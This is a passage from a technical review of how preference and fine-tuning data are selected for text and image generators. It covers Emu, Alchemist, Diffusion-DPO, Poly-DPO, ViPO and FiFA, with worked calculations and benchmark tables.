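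The claim to beat full-data training also depends on how the paper averages its benchmarks. It divides each score by the full-data score and averages the ratios, which gives small gains on low-scoring benchmarks a lot of weight. With all three criteria, the score on InfoVQA, which tests questions about infographics, rose from 15.5 to 19.8, a ratio of 1.27. On AI2D, which tests science diagrams, it fell from 52.1 to 43.0, a ratio of 0.82. The plain average of the 12 benchmarks scored out of 100 is 38.1 for the selected data and 38.9 for the full data. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, Data-DPO beat random selection but reached only about 94% of full-data performance, even by the paper's measure.

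### DOG-DPO: covering directions of preference

Two preference pairs on different topics can teach a model the same thing, although diversity usually refers to topics or wording. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each pair by the average hidden state of its preferred response minus that of its rejected response. It treats pairs as redundant if their difference vectors point the same way.

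Their pool combines five safety datasets, with 259,000 pairs in total. They find the 50 directions in which the vectors vary most in the largest dataset, then add directions that are important in each of the other datasets but missing from those 50. A pair's features are the squares of its vector's components along all these directions, with unusual values along the added directions given less weight. The pair's quality score is the length q of this feature vector, which measures how much the two responses differ, not whether the label is correct.

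One method combines quality with diversity by multiplying the qualities of two pairs by their similarity K, which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as the features move apart. These products form a matrix, and the goal is to find the subset whose matrix has the largest determinant. For two pairs, the determinant is q₁²q₂²(1 − K²). Suppose the subset already contains a pair of quality 1. Adding another pair of quality 1 with a similarity of 0.99 gives a determinant of 0.02. Adding a pair of quality 0.6 with a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.35, so this pair is the better choice despite its lower quality. The full method adds pairs one at a time, giving 90% of the weight to the increase in the determinant's logarithm and 10% to quality alone.

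Squaring the features discards their signs, which are part of the information the method is meant to use. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its difference vector but doesn't change the squares of the vector's components along the 50 main directions. A pair that teaches a model to refuse a harmful request can therefore have the same squared features as one that teaches it to comply, so the method can't be relied on to find wrong labels.

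The researchers measured robustness as the average percentage of attacks that failed on four tests of harmful requests and attempts to bypass safety training:

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 10,000 | Llama 3.2 3B, 30,000 | Gemma 3 1B, 10,000 | Gemma 3 1B, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.0 | 81.1 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| Chosen by a reward model | 85.6 | 96.0 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| DOG-DPO, no diversity term | 90.8 | 96.1 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
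| DOG-DPO | 95.6 | 96.6 | 76.5 | 77.3 |

Llama scored 97.7 and Gemma 74.4 when trained on all 259,000 pairs. The diversity term added about 4 or 5 points with 10,000 pairs but only about half a point with 30,000, presumably because a larger subset already covers most directions. With Llama and 30,000 pairs, choosing pairs with a reward model did almost as well.

A model can resist attacks by refusing more often, so the researchers also tested the 30,000-pair models on 250 safe prompts. The Llama model refused 15.7% of them, compared with 12.8% before preference training and 16.0% after training on random pairs. Selection and training together took just under two hours, while training on the full pool took about 13 hours. Computing the hidden states took 24 minutes of the two hours, and choosing the pairs took less than 15 seconds.

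## What changes when the examples are images?

Choosing single images for supervised fine-tuning raises few new problems, because a developer can score how an image looks and how well it fits its caption. Preference pairs are harder to choose, partly because a person comparing two images weighs several qualities at once. Implicit margins and many other scores used for text data also depend on log-probabilities, which diffusion models don't provide in a convenient form.

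### A few thousand good images

The closest image counterpart to LIMA is Emu, a generator that Meta built in 2023. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, pre-trained it on 1.1 billion captioned images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 very attractive ones. Two years later, researchers at the Russian company Yandex released a similar public set of 3,350 images, which Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemist*, describe. Both teams filtered an enormous pool in stages:

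| Stage | Emu | Alchemist |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | Billions | About 10 billion |
| After basic automatic filters | A few hundred million | About 1 billion |
| After finer automatic filters | 200,000 | About 300 million |
| After a first round of human filtering | 20,000 | – |
| Final set | 2,000, chosen by annotators who knew photography | 3,350, chosen by a score from a diffusion model |
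| Captions | Written by hand | Written by a captioning model |

Emu's automatic filters removed images that were offensive, had a lot of overlaid text or did not match their captions. They also used signals such as the number of likes. The annotators then judged composition, lighting, colour and whether the image told a story. Fine-tuning ran for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images, or 480 passes through the set. Dai and colleagues stopped while the loss was still falling, because longer training on so few images made the model worse at depicting a wide range of things.

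Annotators preferred the fine-tuned model's images for visual appeal in 82.9% of comparisons on PartiPrompts, a public set of test prompts, and the pre-trained model's in 15.4%. Prompt matching also improved, with the fine-tuned model judged better in 36.7% of cases, worse in 21.0%, and tied in the rest. Dai and colleagues suspect that the hand-written captions caused the better match, in which case part of the improvement came from rewriting the data rather than selecting it.

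They also fine-tuned Emu on random subsets of the 2,000 images. Its win rate for visual appeal against SDXL, a leading open model at the time, was 24.8% without fine-tuning, 60.3% with 100 images, 63.2% with 1,000 and 67.0% with all 2,000. The first 100 images produced most of the gain, but more images of the same quality still helped. The experiment varied only the number of images, so it doesn't show how much the two rounds of human filtering added.

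In Alchemist's last stage, a diffusion model scored the images. Startsev and colleagues added some noise to each image, gave the model a fixed prompt of keywords such as "complex", "aesthetic" and "blurry", and measured how strongly each keyword activated each of the model's cross-attention layers, which link words to parts of the image. They used 1,000 images they had rated by hand to find the combinations of keyword and layer that best separated good images from poor ones. An image's score was the sum of its activations for those combinations. The method kept about one in 90,000 of the images that reached this stage, but its standard of quality came from a small set of human ratings.

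Annotators compared five Stable Diffusion models before and after fine-tuning on the selected images. The fine-tuned versions won 57 to 69% of comparisons on aesthetic quality and 67 to 81% on complexity (richness of detail). They won 49 to 57% on prompt match, and most of these differences were not significant. The trade-off was in visible defects, where the fine-tuned version of the largest model, SD3.5 Large, won only 41% of comparisons. Startsev and colleagues suggest that a richer scene gives the model more chances to make small errors. Prompt match held steady partly because they decided when to stop training by looking for the checkpoint with the best aesthetics and complexity and no significant decline on anything else.

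Relaxing the final threshold produced sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 images. Models trained on the original 3,350 images beat those trained on the larger sets on aesthetics in all ten comparisons and on complexity in nine. But on prompt match, the two oldest models won only 43 to 46% of the time when trained on the original set, so strict selection may have made them slightly less accurate.

The choice of score affected prompt match much more than aesthetics. Compared with models trained on the same number of images picked by ordinary classifiers for complexity, aesthetics and technical quality, the Alchemist versions won 78 to 94% of comparisons on prompt match and 46 to 63% on aesthetics. Startsev and colleagues blame strict thresholds that left too narrow a range of content. A selection rule can thus pick images that look good and still make a model worse at following prompts.

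Other evidence on the best size is mixed. *CRAFT* (2026) ranks images by a weighted sum of HPS and PickScore, which predict human preferences (0.4 each), and an aesthetic score (0.2). Training on the top-ranked part of its 2,312 images produced a better model than training on the whole set, although the tests used some of the same scores as the selection. However, *Fine-T2I* (2026) reports consistent improvements from a large collection of synthetic and real images, so a good set need not be small. A different method also called *Alchemist* (2025) trains a small model to rate images using gradients, much as influence methods do for text. Training on the half of the data it selected produced a better model than training on all the data, and its selections also worked for larger models and other model families.

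### From log-probabilities to denoising errors

A diffusion model generates an image through many denoising steps, and many different paths could end in the same image. The ordinary DPO loss requires the image's probability, which is intractable because it is an integral over all of these paths. Diffusion-DPO, a method by Bram Wallace and colleagues, therefore compares the probabilities of whole paths.

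Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, summarise the rest of the derivation. Sampling the paths by which the model would have reached a given image is also impractical, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training. The change in log-probability then becomes a change in denoising error. For an image x with prompt c, a step t and a noise sample ε, write

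$$s(x;t,\varepsilon) = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2.$$

This is positive if the model in training predicts the noise better than the reference model does. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_w,x_l),\,t,\,\varepsilon_w,\,\varepsilon_l}\Big[\log\sigma\big(B\,[\,s(x_w;t,\varepsilon_w) - s(x_l;t,\varepsilon_l)\,]\big)\Big],$$

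where x_w is the preferred image, x_l is the rejected one, and B combines β, the number of steps and a weight for each step that researchers usually hold constant. Strictly, the average over steps and noise belongs inside σ. Moving it outside gives an upper bound on the intended loss, and it means that each update needs only one random step and one noise sample per image.

Here are two draws for the same pair, with invented errors and B = 200:

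| | Preferred image: reference error → model error | Rejected image: reference error → model error | Difference in improvement | Difference × B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.240 → 0.236 | 0.250 → 0.251 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Draw 2 | 0.110 → 0.111 | 0.120 → 0.118 | −0.003 | −0.6 | 1.037 |

In draw 1 the model has improved more on the preferred image, and in draw 2 it has improved more on the rejected one. The average scaled margin is 0.2, which would give a loss of 0.598. The average of the two losses is 0.675, which is higher, as an upper bound must be. As with text, the margin can grow while the model gets worse at both images.

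### The price of an implicit margin

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) defines an image's implicit reward as its expected improvement in denoising error over all steps and noise samples. Four forward passes, one for each output under each model, are enough to calculate the implicit margin of a text pair exactly, but for an image pair they give only one random draw from this average.

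Suppose the scaled margin varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 64 draws, or 256 passes per pair. Pick-a-Pic v2, a widely used public dataset, has about 960,000 pairs, so scoring them all would take about 245 million passes, compared with 3.8 million for the same number of text pairs. Many of the images appear in more than one pair, and reusing their scores would roughly halve the total. With far fewer draws, the pairs with the largest estimated margins would often be those whose estimates were too high by chance.

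*d-TreeRPO* (2025) describes two ways to make each draw more informative and so reduce variance in diffusion models for text. One is to spread the draws over many steps instead of repeating them at a few, and the other is to use the same random draws for the model and its reference. Diffusion-DPO already uses the same noise for both models.

The steps also contribute unequally, and taking more draws does not correct this. Kang and colleagues measured implicit rewards on 500 Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs in each of ten ranges of steps. The scale of the rewards varied greatly, from small in the early, noisy steps, when the model settles the layout, to larger in the later steps, when it fills in texture. A plain average will therefore mostly reflect fine detail. If people preferred an image for its layout, its measured margin could be small or even negative. Kang and colleagues give the early steps more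 weight in training, and selection by implicit margin would probably need a similar correction.

External margins are more stable because they usually come from a model that scores the finished image once. Even a reward model that works on noisy images can be fairly consistent. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) scored each pair ten times at each noise level with a reward model built from a diffusion model. The scores varied much more at high noise, but the ranking of the two images seldom changed. However, that model was trained to compare images. An implicit margin is the difference between two small changes in error, so it may well be less stable.

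### Which text criteria carry over

FiFA, the weighted sum mentioned earlier, selects image pairs without using implicit margins. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, score each pair by

$$|r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)| + \alpha\,Q(c) + \gamma \log d_k(c).$$

Here r is a reward model for images, Q is a language model's rating of the prompt from 0 to 10, and d_k is the distance from the prompt's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts. The constants α and γ set the balance. These three terms correspond to text criteria, but other text criteria are harder to translate:

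| Criterion for text | Counterpart for images | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| External margin from a reward model | Difference in PickScore or HPS | Well, though the scorer may have learned from the same labels |
| Quality of the response | Aesthetic or technical quality of the image | Fairly well, but it ignores the prompt |
| Quality of the instruction | Language model's rating of the prompt | Well |
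| Diversity of instructions | Distance between prompt embeddings | Well, but it ignores variety among images |
| Influence | Gradients of the denoising loss | Possible, but each gradient depends on the step and noise |
| Implicit margin | Difference in denoising improvement | Poorly, because it is noisy and needs many passes |
| Perplexity and IFD | Denoising error, with and without the prompt | No clean counterpart |
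| Response length | Complexity of the image | No clean counterpart |

PickScore and HPS both use a network trained to place matching images and texts close together, then trained further on human choices to predict which images people prefer. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so its agreement with a Pick-a-Pic label is not independent evidence that the label is right. FiFA also takes the absolute value of the margin, so a pair on which PickScore strongly contradicts the human label ranks as high as one on which it strongly agrees.

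Unlike a rating of responses, the prompt rating used by Yang and colleagues measures whether the prompt itself is clear, suitably difficult and free of harmful content. They check this because users of a public image generator write many prompts that are garbled, sexual or violent. Selecting by margin alone lowered the average prompt rating from 6.81 for the full dataset to 5.71 for the pairs with the largest margins.

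FiFA measures diversity over the whole pool rather than the subset chosen so far, which avoids repeated comparisons. But if two prompts are nearly identical, both lose points, whereas DEITA would keep the better one. FiFA initially allows at most five pairs per prompt to limit repetition.

One could imitate IFD by dividing the denoising error with the prompt by the error without it. But denoising error depends heavily on the image's texture and the noise level, and a clear sky is easier to denoise than a forest, whatever the prompt. Estimating the ratio would also require many noise draws. Generated images usually have a fixed size, so the nearest equivalent to text length is how much they contain. Alchemist's results suggest that complexity behaves somewhat like text length, since a model trained on complex images produces more complex ones, which raters may or may not consider an improvement.

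### Nearly a million pairs, 59,000 prompts

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collects its pairs through a web app in which a user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again, so the preferred image can appear in several pairs in a row. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 58,960 prompts, 928,068 images and 959,040 pairs in the second version, or about 16 pairs per prompt. *FestDPO* (2026) gives 851,293 pairs for the same prompts, probably because it leaves out ties. The dataset has far fewer prompts than its number of pairs suggests, and a rule that ranks pairs one by one can easily select most of its pairs from a few prompts.

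The images are 512 to 768 pixels in size and come from older generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and versions of SDXL. Users choose between the two images the app shows them, so a label may mean only that one flawed image is less bad than the other. Training a newer model on such a pair may teach it little, since it may already produce better images than either. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images has the same problem. A large score margin doesn't rule this out, because two poor images can be far apart in score.

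Many of the choices are also close. Yang and colleagues found that most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 have small PickScore margins, and that images in such pairs often differ only in style. *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found a large overlap between the distributions of preferred and rejected images. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) grouped Pick-a-Pic judgements by prompt and by the two models that made the images. Among the comparisons it classed as near-ties, the typical split was 54.5% to 45.5%, so a single person's choice is close to a coin toss. By a standard calculation, it takes roughly 1,000 judgements to detect a lead that small reliably.

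Newer datasets can have the same problem. *OSPO* (2025) examined 16,000 image pairs that a model had generated and ranked itself. In some pairs, both images matched the prompt completely or both failed to match it at all, but the model still had to rank one higher.

### Preferences that conflict

An image can be beautiful but show the wrong number of dogs, just as a text answer can be accurate but badly written. Li, Wu and colleagues scored every pair in Pick-a-Pic v2 with five automatic measures: PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, an aesthetic score and CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its text. The same image scored higher on all five in only 20.79% of pairs. They conclude that most pairs contain conflicting preferences, and that this is a main reason training on more of this data stops helping.

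That figure does not by itself show that aesthetics and prompt match conflict, because imperfect measures could produce the same result. Five measures choosing independently at random would all agree on 6.25% of pairs. If one image in each pair were better, and each measure ranked it higher 73% of the time with independent errors, all five would agree on about 21% of pairs. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, though, and the measures do capture different qualities, so some of the conflict is probably real.

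Keeping only the pairs on which all five measures agree would leave about 199,000, which is plenty for training. But it would discard pairs in which one image is better in an important respect and slightly worse in another. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) criticises training on non-conflicting pairs alone as an inefficient use of the data. The filter would also tend to favour pairs in which one image is plainly bad, and a model might not learn finer distinctions from those.

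A preference label can also be right for one part of an image's generation and wrong for another. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues give the example of two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges with the dog's body. Diffusion-DPO applies the label for the finished image to every denoising step. The label is right for the early steps, which determine the layout, but wrong for the later ones, which add the details. Dropping the pair would remove the wrong label for the later steps but also lose the correct one for the early steps.

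Their alternative, SPO, creates new pairs at each step. The model generates several versions of the next step from the same partly denoised image, and a preference model trained on noisy images picks the best and the worst. These versions differ only in small details, so differences in layout don't dominate the comparison. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar method, LPO, but LPO keeps a pair only if the gap in scores exceeds a threshold for that step. This is in effect selection by external margin, applied to single steps instead of finished images.

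Better detail doesn't necessarily improve prompt match. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, SPO lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 42.3 to 41.5 and SDXL's from 55.6 to 52.8. LPO raised the two models' original scores to 48.8 and 59.9. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that SPO offers limited help with prompt match.

### Reweighting the pairs

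Poly-DPO, which Li, Wu and colleagues introduce along with their dataset, keeps every pair and changes the loss. Let p be σ of the scaled margin, the model's probability that the labelled winner is better. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Poly-DPO}} = -\log p + \alpha(1-p).$$

The ordinary DPO gradient has weight 1 − p, and the extra term changes this to (1 − p)(1 + αp). With α = 8, the value that worked best on Pick-a-Pic v2, the weights are:

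| p | DPO weight | Poly-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Poly-DPO thus gives the most weight to uncertain pairs rather than to confidently misordered ones, whose labels are the most suspect. This resembles a soft version of selecting pairs with small absolute margins, except that p comes from one random step and noise sample, so the same pair can count a great deal in one update and much less in the next. All the weights in the table also rise, so part of the effect may be like that of a higher learning rate.

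After training on Pick-a-Pic v2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 49.9 on GenEval with Poly-DPO and 43.0 with Diffusion-DPO. SDXL scored 60.3 with Poly-DPO and 58.0 with Diffusion-DPO. The Diffusion-DPO results come from models its developers released, so differences in training settings could account for some of the gap.

Training can also use more than the winner's label. Most prompts in Pick-a-Pic have several images, and Wang and colleagues train on all of them at once. They turn the images' reward scores into shares that add up to 1, then subtract the average share from each. If three images have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. A middling image then has almost no effect, whereas training on separate pairs would push the model toward it when the other image is worse and away from it when the other is better.

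### Rebuilding the pairs

Developers of recent generators often create new pairs instead of cleaning up old ones. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes how annotators chose the best and worst of several images the model generated from the same prompt. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a more automated method. For each prompt, the developers took a high-quality image from their collection, generated a second one with the fine-tuned model, and used several automatic scorers to determine which was better. Both methods produce pairs that include the current model's own outputs, which an old public dataset cannot contain.

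The ViPO dataset takes rebuilding much further, with a million image pairs at 1,024 pixels, each with its own prompt, and 300,000 video pairs. The image pairs fall into five equal groups: aesthetics, prompt match, rendering of written text, portraits and composition. Separating these qualities is meant to prevent one label from standing for several conflicting judgements.

The labelling differs between groups. For prompt match, one generator makes both images, but one of the prompts has one to three altered details, such as the weather or a person's clothing, and the image made from it is automatically the loser. For text within images, software first checks whether each image contains the right characters, and a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, decides the unclear cases. Three such models vote on aesthetics and composition.

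Li, Wu and colleagues checked the labels by having 18 people judge a sample of 40 image pairs from each group. The automatic labels matched the majority of human judgements 84.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the average individual. Agreement was highest for aesthetics (95.0%) and prompt match (92.5%).

SD3.5 Medium was trained in two stages, first on the winning images alone and then on the pairs. Its GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 after the first stage and 0.83 after the second, so most of that gain came from imitating good images. The pairs mattered more for following long prompts and rendering text. SD3.5 Medium's score on DPG-Bench, which tests long prompts, stayed at 84.2 after the first stage and rose to 87.7 after the second. FLUX.1-dev, another open generator, rendered 49% of words correctly before training, 21% after training on the winning images, and 69% after training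 on the pairs.

On ViPO, the best value of α was close to zero, the value at which Poly-DPO becomes ordinary Diffusion-DPO, and nearby values worked about equally well. Li, Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reweighting is unnecessary when the data is good. That is plausible, but ViPO differs from Pick-a-Pic v2 in its generators, resolution, prompts and labelling, and the model in this test had already been trained on ViPO's winning images. Any of these could have changed the best value of α. Isolating the effect of cleaner labels would require relabelling the same Pick-a-Pic images and repeating the test.

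## How well do methods for selecting image preference pairs work?

FiFA, which chooses image pairs by a weighted sum, offers the most direct evidence. It cut Pick-a-Pic v2 from about 850,000 pairs to 5,000. People preferred images from an SDXL model trained on the 5,000 pairs to those from one trained on the full data, by 54.8% to 37.0%. But the two models also had different training settings and training times, so the choice of pairs may explain only part of the lead. Most later methods change the images or the loss as well as the selection, which makes the effect of selection even harder to isolate.

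### How FiFA scores a pair

Yang and colleagues score each pair by its absolute margin, plus α times a rating of the prompt, plus γ times the logarithm of the prompt's distance to a near neighbour. For Pick-a-Pic, the margin comes from PickScore, GPT-3.5 rates the prompt from 0 to 10, and α and γ are both 0.5. GPT-3.5 is instructed to favour prompts of moderate difficulty that would teach a model several concepts, and to give sexual content a 0. "A man with a hat" got a 3, and a long prompt about a teddy bear and a sunken steam train got an 8.

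The distance term comes from a method of estimating entropy, which here measures how widely a set of prompts is spread. When prompts are close together, the logarithm of the distance between neighbours is strongly negative, so the average of these logarithms rises as the set spreads out. FiFA uses distances within the whole pool because finding the subset with the highest entropy is infeasible.

The selection depends heavily on the scales of the three terms. PickScore margins in this pool are mostly between 0 and 0.1, so with α at 0.5, a single rating point would outweigh almost any margin, and the method would in effect select prompts rather than pairs. The published formula has no rescaling, but the results imply that the researchers rescaled at least one term. With α at 0.1, the selected prompts had an average rating of 6.55, below the pool's 6.81, which would be very unlikely if the method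 selected mainly by rating. Multiplying PickScore by 100, as the paper does in its results table, would make the terms comparable.

On that scale, three invented pairs would score as follows:

| Pair | Preferred image's PickScore minus the other's | Prompt rating | Distance | FiFA score | Score with signed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 8 | 0.60 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| B | 6.0 | 3 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
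| C | −5.0 | 8 | 0.50 | 8.7 | −1.3 |

For pair A, the sum is 4.0 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × log 0.60, or 4.0 + 4.0 − 0.3. Pair B has a wider margin but ranks below A because its prompt is poor and nearly duplicates another prompt. Pair C ranks first even though PickScore gives its rejected image a much higher score than its preferred one.

FiFA selects at most five pairs per prompt, but doubles this cap if too few pairs remain to fill the budget. The 5,000 selected pairs came from about 2,000 prompts, an average of about 2.5 pairs per prompt, compared with about 14 in the full pool.

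### The argument from optimal design

Yang and colleagues connect the margin and diversity terms to optimal design, a branch of statistics about which measurements to take when each one is expensive. Suppose that an image's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and let φ be the difference between the features of two images. The goal is to estimate the weights from noisy measurements of reward differences. If π_i is the share of measurements spent on pair i, define

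$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}, \qquad g(\pi) = \max_i\; \phi_i^{\top} V(\pi)^{-1} \phi_i.$$

Here g is the greatest uncertainty about any pair's reward difference, and the number of measurements needed for a given accuracy is proportional to g. A G-optimal design minimizes g and, by a classical theorem, also maximizes the determinant of V. The determinant grows when the differences φ are large and when they point in many directions, so in theory the best pairs to choose have large and varied differences. With a single feature, one pair with φ = 3 gives as much information as nine pairs with φ = 1, because the signal is three times as strong and the noise is the same.

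Users of Pick-a-Pic chose between two images rather than measuring reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with one feature whose true weight is 1, the information in such a label is φ²σ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)), where φ is the difference in that feature between the two images and σ is the logistic function. This is 0.20 at φ = 1, 0.41 at φ = 3 and only 0.09 at φ = 6, because almost everyone would label the last pair the same way. By this calculation, pairs with fairly wide margins are more informative than those with the very widest, but the experiments suggest otherwise. When Yang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the widest margins before running FiFA, the trained model's PickScore fell significantly.

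According to the theory, the feature differences between images should also vary from pair to pair, but FiFA measures variety among prompts. DOG-DPO is closer to the theorem in this respect because it selects text pairs that cover different directions of preference.

Optimal design helps explain the absolute value in the formula. Someone choosing pairs before labelling doesn't know the winner, and φφᵀ is the same whichever image wins. But the pairs in FiFA's pool already have labels, some of them wrong.

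### 5,000 pairs against the full dataset

The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The table gives average scores on 446 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with PickScore and HPS multiplied by 100. FiFA's GPU hours include the time spent scoring the pool.

| Model and training data | GPU hours | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, no preference training | – | 20.82 | 26.26 | 5.32 |
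| SD1.5, full data | 56.2 | 21.19 | 26.37 | 5.42 |
| SD1.5, FiFA | 13.6 | 21.64 | 26.95 | 5.52 |
| SDXL, no preference training | – | 22.23 | 26.85 | 5.83 |
| SDXL, full data | 1,760.4 | 22.73 | 27.32 | 5.82 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 18.3 | 22.76 | 27.42 | 5.89 |

Compared with training on the full data, FiFA more than doubled SD1.5's gain in PickScore, but on SDXL it scored only 0.03 higher. The paper measured SDXL before fine-tuning twice on these prompts and got 22.23 and 22.28, so the 0.03 lead is within the noise, and the selected pairs did about as well as the full data on SDXL.

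Most of the saving in GPU hours comes from a shorter run. The full-data SDXL model was already released and had trained for 1,000 steps, and Yang and colleagues estimated its 1,760 GPU hours by timing the first 20 steps. They trained their own model for 100 steps of 128 pairs, or 12,800 pairs in all. If the released model used 2,048 pairs per step, as their full-data SD1.5 run did, it was trained on about two million. A 100-step run on random pairs would have taken less time than FiFA, because random pairs need no scoring.

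The runs also differed in learning rate and batch size. For SD1.5, the full-data run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ and 2,048 pairs per step, while the FiFA run used a learning rate ten times as high and 128 pairs per step, going through its 5,000 pairs about 26 times. Yang and colleagues took the full-data settings from the original Diffusion-DPO paper, which is reasonable, but those settings may not suit a short run. On SD1.5, random selection produced a lower PickScore than FiFA, so selecting pairs by score did help by that measure. The paper has no such comparison for SDXL.

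### When the selector is also the judge

PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic's labels, then used to select pairs from the same dataset and to evaluate the resulting model. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call reusing the same source of preferences for labelling and training "double-dipping". Reusing it for evaluation as well makes the test circular. If PickScore overrates saturated colours, for example, the pairs with the widest score margins will often have a saturated winner. The model will learn to produce saturated images, and its PickScore will rise as a result.

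Yang and colleagues' second experiment gives some idea of the size of this effect. They repeated the selection on the HPSv2 training set, which is also public and has about 645,000 pairs, and calculated the margins with HPS instead of PickScore. For both models and all three sets of test prompts, training on FiFA's selection gave a higher HPS than training on the full data, but a slightly lower PickScore. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, SDXL's HPS was 27.26 with FiFA and 26.98 with the full data. Its PickScore with FiFA was 22.24, no better than the 22.28 it scored before fine-tuning.

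The gains in the first experiment carried over better to other metrics. Compared with training on the full data, selecting pairs by PickScore also raised SD1.5's HPS from 26.37 to 26.95 and increased its aesthetic score. This is evidence of a broader improvement, though PickScore and HPS are built on similar networks and may share some biases. Yang and colleagues used a third reward model, ImageReward, both to select pairs and to judge the result, so that test is also circular.

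### What people preferred

The human study is the best evidence that FiFA's improvement is not just an artefact of PickScore. Yang and colleagues took 400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, divided equally among photos, paintings, anime and concept art. Three annotators per prompt compared an image from the FiFA version of SDXL with one from the released full-data version:

| Question | FiFA preferred | Full data preferred | Tie |
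|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 54.8% | 37.0% | 8.2% |
| Visual appeal | 54.3% | 37.2% | 8.5% |
| Match to the prompt | 46.3% | 31.2% | 22.5% |

The overall lead of 17.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is only about 5 points, even if the three judgements of each prompt are counted as one.

The automatic scores for the same benchmark were much closer, with a PickScore of 23.17 for FiFA and 23.10 for the full data. PickScore may be too insensitive to separate two good versions of SDXL. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had people compare 500 pairs of SDXL images. PickScore matched human preferences on only 57.6% of the pairs, excluding ties, compared with 79.8% on the HPDv2 test set. Although circular evaluation can make a method look better than it is, PickScore may have hidden a real gain in this case.

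The study still doesn't show what caused the gain. It compared a short run on selected pairs with a long run on all pairs, but didn't test SDXL models trained for 100 steps on random pairs or on the pairs with the widest margins. People may have disliked some effect of the longer run on the released model. The study is therefore better evidence for FiFA as a complete recipe than for its scoring rule.

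### Which parts of the score matter

Yang and colleagues tested each selection criterion separately by training SD1.5 and measuring its PickScore. Selecting by margin alone accounted for most of the gain. Pairs with the smallest margins gave the worst results, and selecting by prompt quality or diversity alone made no clear difference. Adding both to the margin improved the score slightly more. Because PickScore was used to calculate the margins as well as the final score, this comparison was likely to favour the margin.

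FiFA also beat selection by DPO loss, by coverage of image and text embeddings, and by the score of the preferred image alone. The last comparison suggests that a high-scoring preferred image isn't enough and that the contrast within a pair also matters.

Diversity mattered more when the pool was repetitive. In a small trial, Yang and colleagues built a pool of prompts that occurred more than 20 times or shared common keywords. FiFA performed about as well as training on the full data, but its performance dropped without the distance term. In the ordinary pool, selecting by margin alone reduced the prompts' word entropy from 8.05 to 7.18, and setting γ to 1 raised it to 7.56. Part of the drop is expected because a sample of 5,000 pairs contains fewer distinct words than 850,000 pairs.

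The researchers tried budgets from 500 to 50,000 pairs. PickScore rose as the budget grew to 5,000, then fell. They suggest that models overfit to very small sets, while larger sets include pairs with narrower margins and poorer prompts. They expect the best budget to be larger for a better pool, so 5,000 is not a general recommendation. Training length could also have affected the results. If every run had the same number of steps, the 50,000-pair run used each pair a tenth as often as the 5,000-pair run.

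FiFA was not very sensitive to its weights. It worked with α between 0.1 and 1.0 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0.5 was best for both. This comparison used the same Pick-a-Pic test prompts as the main results, which gives FiFA a slight advantage in those results, though the same weights also worked on the HPSv2 training data.

### The test for harmful images

Yang and colleagues tested whether rating the prompts makes a model safer by generating 200 images for each of three prompts: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". Three of the researchers labelled every image as harmful or not, counting nudity and vulgarity as harmful, and used the majority label. The models were versions of SDXL, according to the project page.

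Training on all of Pick-a-Pic raised the share of harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt. The model trained with FiFA produced fewer harmful images than the original model. A shorter training run alone could explain why FiFA produced fewer harmful images than training on the full dataset, but not why it improved on the original model, so the selected pairs probably helped.

The test doesn't show which part of the score was responsible. The prompt rating is the obvious candidate, since selecting by margin alone lowered the average rating, but no model was trained without it. The test also used only three prompts, all about women, so it provides little evidence about violence or other kinds of harm. The people who labelled the images had developed the method.

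### Labels that PickScore contradicts

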